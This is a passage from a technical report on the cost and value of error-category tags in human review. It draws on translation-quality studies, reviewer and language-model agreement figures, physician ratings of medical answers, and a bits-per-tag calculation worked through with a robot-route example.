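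Changing the interface can save as much time as dropping the category. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed reviewers three translations of the same text at once instead of one. The average time per segment fell by 31 per cent, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and reviewers' scores were closer together. Part of the saving came from reviewers marking fewer errors, since the time per marked error fell by only 13 per cent. The reviewers didn't name categories, but there is no obvious reason why a similar layout couldn't help people who do.

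Giving reviewers existing labels to correct seems to save less time. According to *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), revising existing MQM labels took 12 per cent less time than labelling from scratch for Chinese-to-English translations, but only 2 per cent less for English-to-German. A developer could instead collect error spans and severities first, then add categories only for the errors that need diagnosis.

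### How often people choose the same category

Naming a category is useful only if people apply the categories consistently. Kocmi and colleagues asked their MQM reviewers to repeat their work after two months. Only 29.3 per cent of errors overlapped with an error the same person had marked before, and 18.9 per cent also had the same category, so reviewers who marked the same place again chose the same category about 65 per cent of the time. Between different reviewers, 50.2 per cent of errors overlapped and 24.1 per cent also had the same category, which is 48 per cent of the overlapping errors.

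*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) studied agreement on individual categories. The table gives F1 scores for English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. Two reviews matched in a named category only if they marked overlapping text and gave it that category. The last column gives the score of whichever of four language models agreed best with people on that row, which makes the models look slightly better than they are.

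| Error | Between people | Best model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Wrong level of formality | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Inconsistency | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The categories are ordered roughly from common to rare. Agreement was only 0.51 even when people just had to mark overlapping text, so part of the low agreement on categories comes from people not noticing the same errors. On a larger set of web pages in 70 language pairs, agreement on any error was 0.36.

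Rarity doesn't fully explain the differences between categories. In the larger set, people reached 0.25 for date formats and 0.23 for currency formats, which were rare, but only 0.13 for awkward style, which was common. A wrong date format is probably easier to recognise than awkward writing. A developer choosing categories should therefore check both how often each fault occurs and how easily reviewers can tell it from the others.

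A study of audio description, which tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening on screen, found similar differences. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) asked one professional working in Italian and one in German to rate descriptions with up to five stars and choose from 24 error tags. Each later reviewed 90 of the descriptions again.

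The star ratings were fairly consistent, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 for the Italian professional and 0.80 for the German one. For the tags, Rios and colleagues divided the number of tags a person used both times by the number used at least once. If someone chose "wrong action" and "missing name" the first time but only "wrong action" the second time, the result would be one half. The averages were 0.53 and 0.56. This measure doesn't correct for chance, so these figures can't be compared exactly with those for the star ratings.

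The corrected scores for individual tags varied widely. In Italian, they were 0.66 for English-sounding phrases but 0.19 for missing names. In German, they were 0.63 for wrongly identified objects but 0.04 for gaps in context. Most tags were too rare in the repeated descriptions to score. One person per language is too few to show what is typical, but the results show that an experienced professional can be consistent about how bad something is and still give a different reason for it the next time.

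### Replacing reviewers with language models

Language models could make category labels much cheaper, if their labels are good enough. Almaghout and colleagues tested four models released in 2025 or early 2026. For English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B matched people on mistranslations, and in the larger set only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did. All four did worse than people on minor errors and most rare categories. About 60 per cent of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The instructions said to give zero for the wrong variety of a language, and people did, but the models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate.

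Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people's overall scores significantly better than people agreed with one another in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse in 7. But 20 of those 25 were pairs without English, for which people agreed with one another especially poorly. Almaghout and colleagues conclude that the models aren't yet reliable substitutes for people, and that beating weak human agreement doesn't show that they are. They do recommend using models to find suspicious human labels. For English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai, for example, Gemini agreed much better with one round of human reviews than with the other, which suggests that one round had problems.

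Newer models do better at locating errors. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared them with professional linguists on English-to-Russian translations. The linguists agreed with one another at an F1 score of 0.455. GPT-5.4 agreed with the linguists at 0.487, and a combination of three models did so at 0.521. One expert review of 10,000 segments costs about $48,920, against $85 for GPT-5.4 and $1,720 for the combination.

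These results strongly support using models to find errors in English-to-Russian translations. In five other language pairs, the combination located errors better than a second human reviewer in three and worse in two. The main scores don't measure whether the models named the right category, so they can't show that the newer models have overcome the weaknesses Almaghout and colleagues found.

The models still needed some careful human labels. Examples that several experts had agreed on improved GPT-5.2's performance, while examples from ordinary campaign reviewers lowered its average F1 score from 0.393 to 0.370. Two good examples were enough for the final system. If this carries over to categories, a developer may get more from a few labels that experts have discussed than from thousands of hurried ones.

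### When smaller units improve agreement

Reviewers can also give more detail by judging sentences separately, without using more categories. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' questions on correctness, relevance and whether they mentioned risks. The physicians sometimes rated the whole answer and sometimes up to six of its sentences one at a time.

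| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences, two ways of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Mention of risks | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a factual claim by reading one sentence, but must consider how the sentences work together to judge relevance. If a warning is missing, the physician has no sentence to mark. Similarly, a reviewer could point to the moment when the robot broke a vase, but would have to judge the whole route to say that it took too long.

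The gain for correctness may be smaller than it looks, because the physicians rated nearly everything correct when they judged single sentences. The average ratings for the three sources of answers were 0.93, 0.98 and 0.99 out of 1. If physicians had marked 97 per cent of sentences correct at random, two of them would have agreed about 94 per cent of the time. The agreement measure is calculated as if guessers chose every rating equally often, so on a three-point scale 94 per cent agreement would score about 0.91. The reported 0.90 is no higher, so it is weak evidence that physicians agreed about which sentences were wrong.

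Judging an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for judging it as a whole. Labelling only half the sentences took about as long as one overall judgement, and ratings based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on all six. Labelling half is sensible for comparing the average quality of different systems, but much riskier for finding individual dangerous statements, because a random three out of six sentences will miss a single bad one half the time.

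### What a tag is worth

The alternative to tags is more plain labels, so the question is how many bits of information a tag adds compared with those. If people disapprove of a share p of items, a bare label carries on average

p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

When reviewers disapprove of 20 per cent of items, an approve-or-disapprove verdict carries an average of 0.72 bits. If every disapproval has one of four equally likely causes, a tag that always names the right one carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Since reviewers tag only the 20 per cent of items they dislike, tagging adds an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.40 bits per item. That is 55 per cent more information than the verdict alone, so tagging is worth up to 55 per cent more time per item.

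Real tags are sometimes wrong. If they are right 70 per cent of the time and the errors are spread evenly over the other three causes, each tag still leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the true cause. It then provides only 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits, or 0.13 bits per item, which justifies spending 18 per cent more time. The last column of the table gives the longest a reviewer should spend on one tag if a plain judgement takes 30 seconds.

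| Tags that are right | Bits added per item | Extra time repaid per item | Longest worthwhile time per tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 55% | 83 s |
| 90% | 0.27 | 38% | 57 s |
| 80% | 0.19 | 27% | 40 s |
| 70% | 0.13 | 18% | 27 s |
| 50% | 0.04 | 6% | 9 s |

A tag can take almost as long as a new judgement and still be worthwhile, even at 70 per cent accuracy, because the reviewer adds a tag only after disapproving. Raising accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent roughly doubles a tag's value.

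The 70 per cent accuracy figure is reasonably consistent with the translation data. Two reviewers with that accuracy would choose the same category 52 per cent of the time (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), and Kocmi's reviewers did so for 48 per cent of overlapping errors. This is only a rough check, because MQM has more than four categories and they aren't equally common.

In the translation study, naming categories took 31 to 44 per cent longer. To justify the extra time under these assumptions, reviewers would have to choose the right category about 84 to 94 per cent of the time, which seems unlikely given how often they disagreed. This is only a rough comparison, because translation reviewers do much more than approve or disapprove, and one segment can contain several errors. It suggests that using MQM's long list yields too few extra bits for the time it takes, but it doesn't show whether the same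 is true of a short list.

The calculation also assumes that bare labels are always right, that each disapproval has exactly one cause, that new items to judge are plentiful, and that every new label is as informative as the last. The last assumption often overstates the value of bare labels, because more disapprovals of routes that are both slow and dirty don't help show which fault caused the disapproval. Four equally likely causes, however, are the best case for a tag. If one cause accounts for 85 per cent of disapprovals and the other three for 5 per cent each, even a perfect tag justifies at most 23 per cent more time.

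### Rare causes that do great damage

The least realistic assumption is that all bits are equally useful. Suppose a person watches 1,000 robot routes and disapproves of 200, 194 because they were slow and 6 because the robot broke a vase. A perfect tag would carry very little information on average, because the reviewer could nearly always guess "slow" without looking. Under this assumption, the tag would justify only about 5 per cent more reviewing time.

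But if a broken vase is 100 times as bad as a delay, the six breakages account for 600 of the 794 points of harm, or 76 per cent. The few tags that identify them matter far more to the robot's owner than their number of bits suggests, because a robot that attributes all 200 disapprovals to slowness will keep breaking vases.

This pattern is milder in translation errors. The professional translators in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* rated inconsistency the most severe category, at 4.50 out of 5, but it made up about 1.5 per cent of errors. Awkward or unnatural phrasing made up 42 per cent and had an average severity of 2.80. The reviewers studied by Almaghout and colleagues also had some of their lowest agreement on inconsistency, with a score of 0.08.

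A small error rate makes rare tags especially unreliable. If the person watching the robot tags 98 per cent of disapproved routes correctly, about 4 of the 194 slow routes will be tagged "broke something", alongside the 6 that belong there, so about 40 per cent of the "broke something" tags will be wrong. A second person could correct most of these mistakes by watching only the routes with that tag, about 10 out of 1,000.
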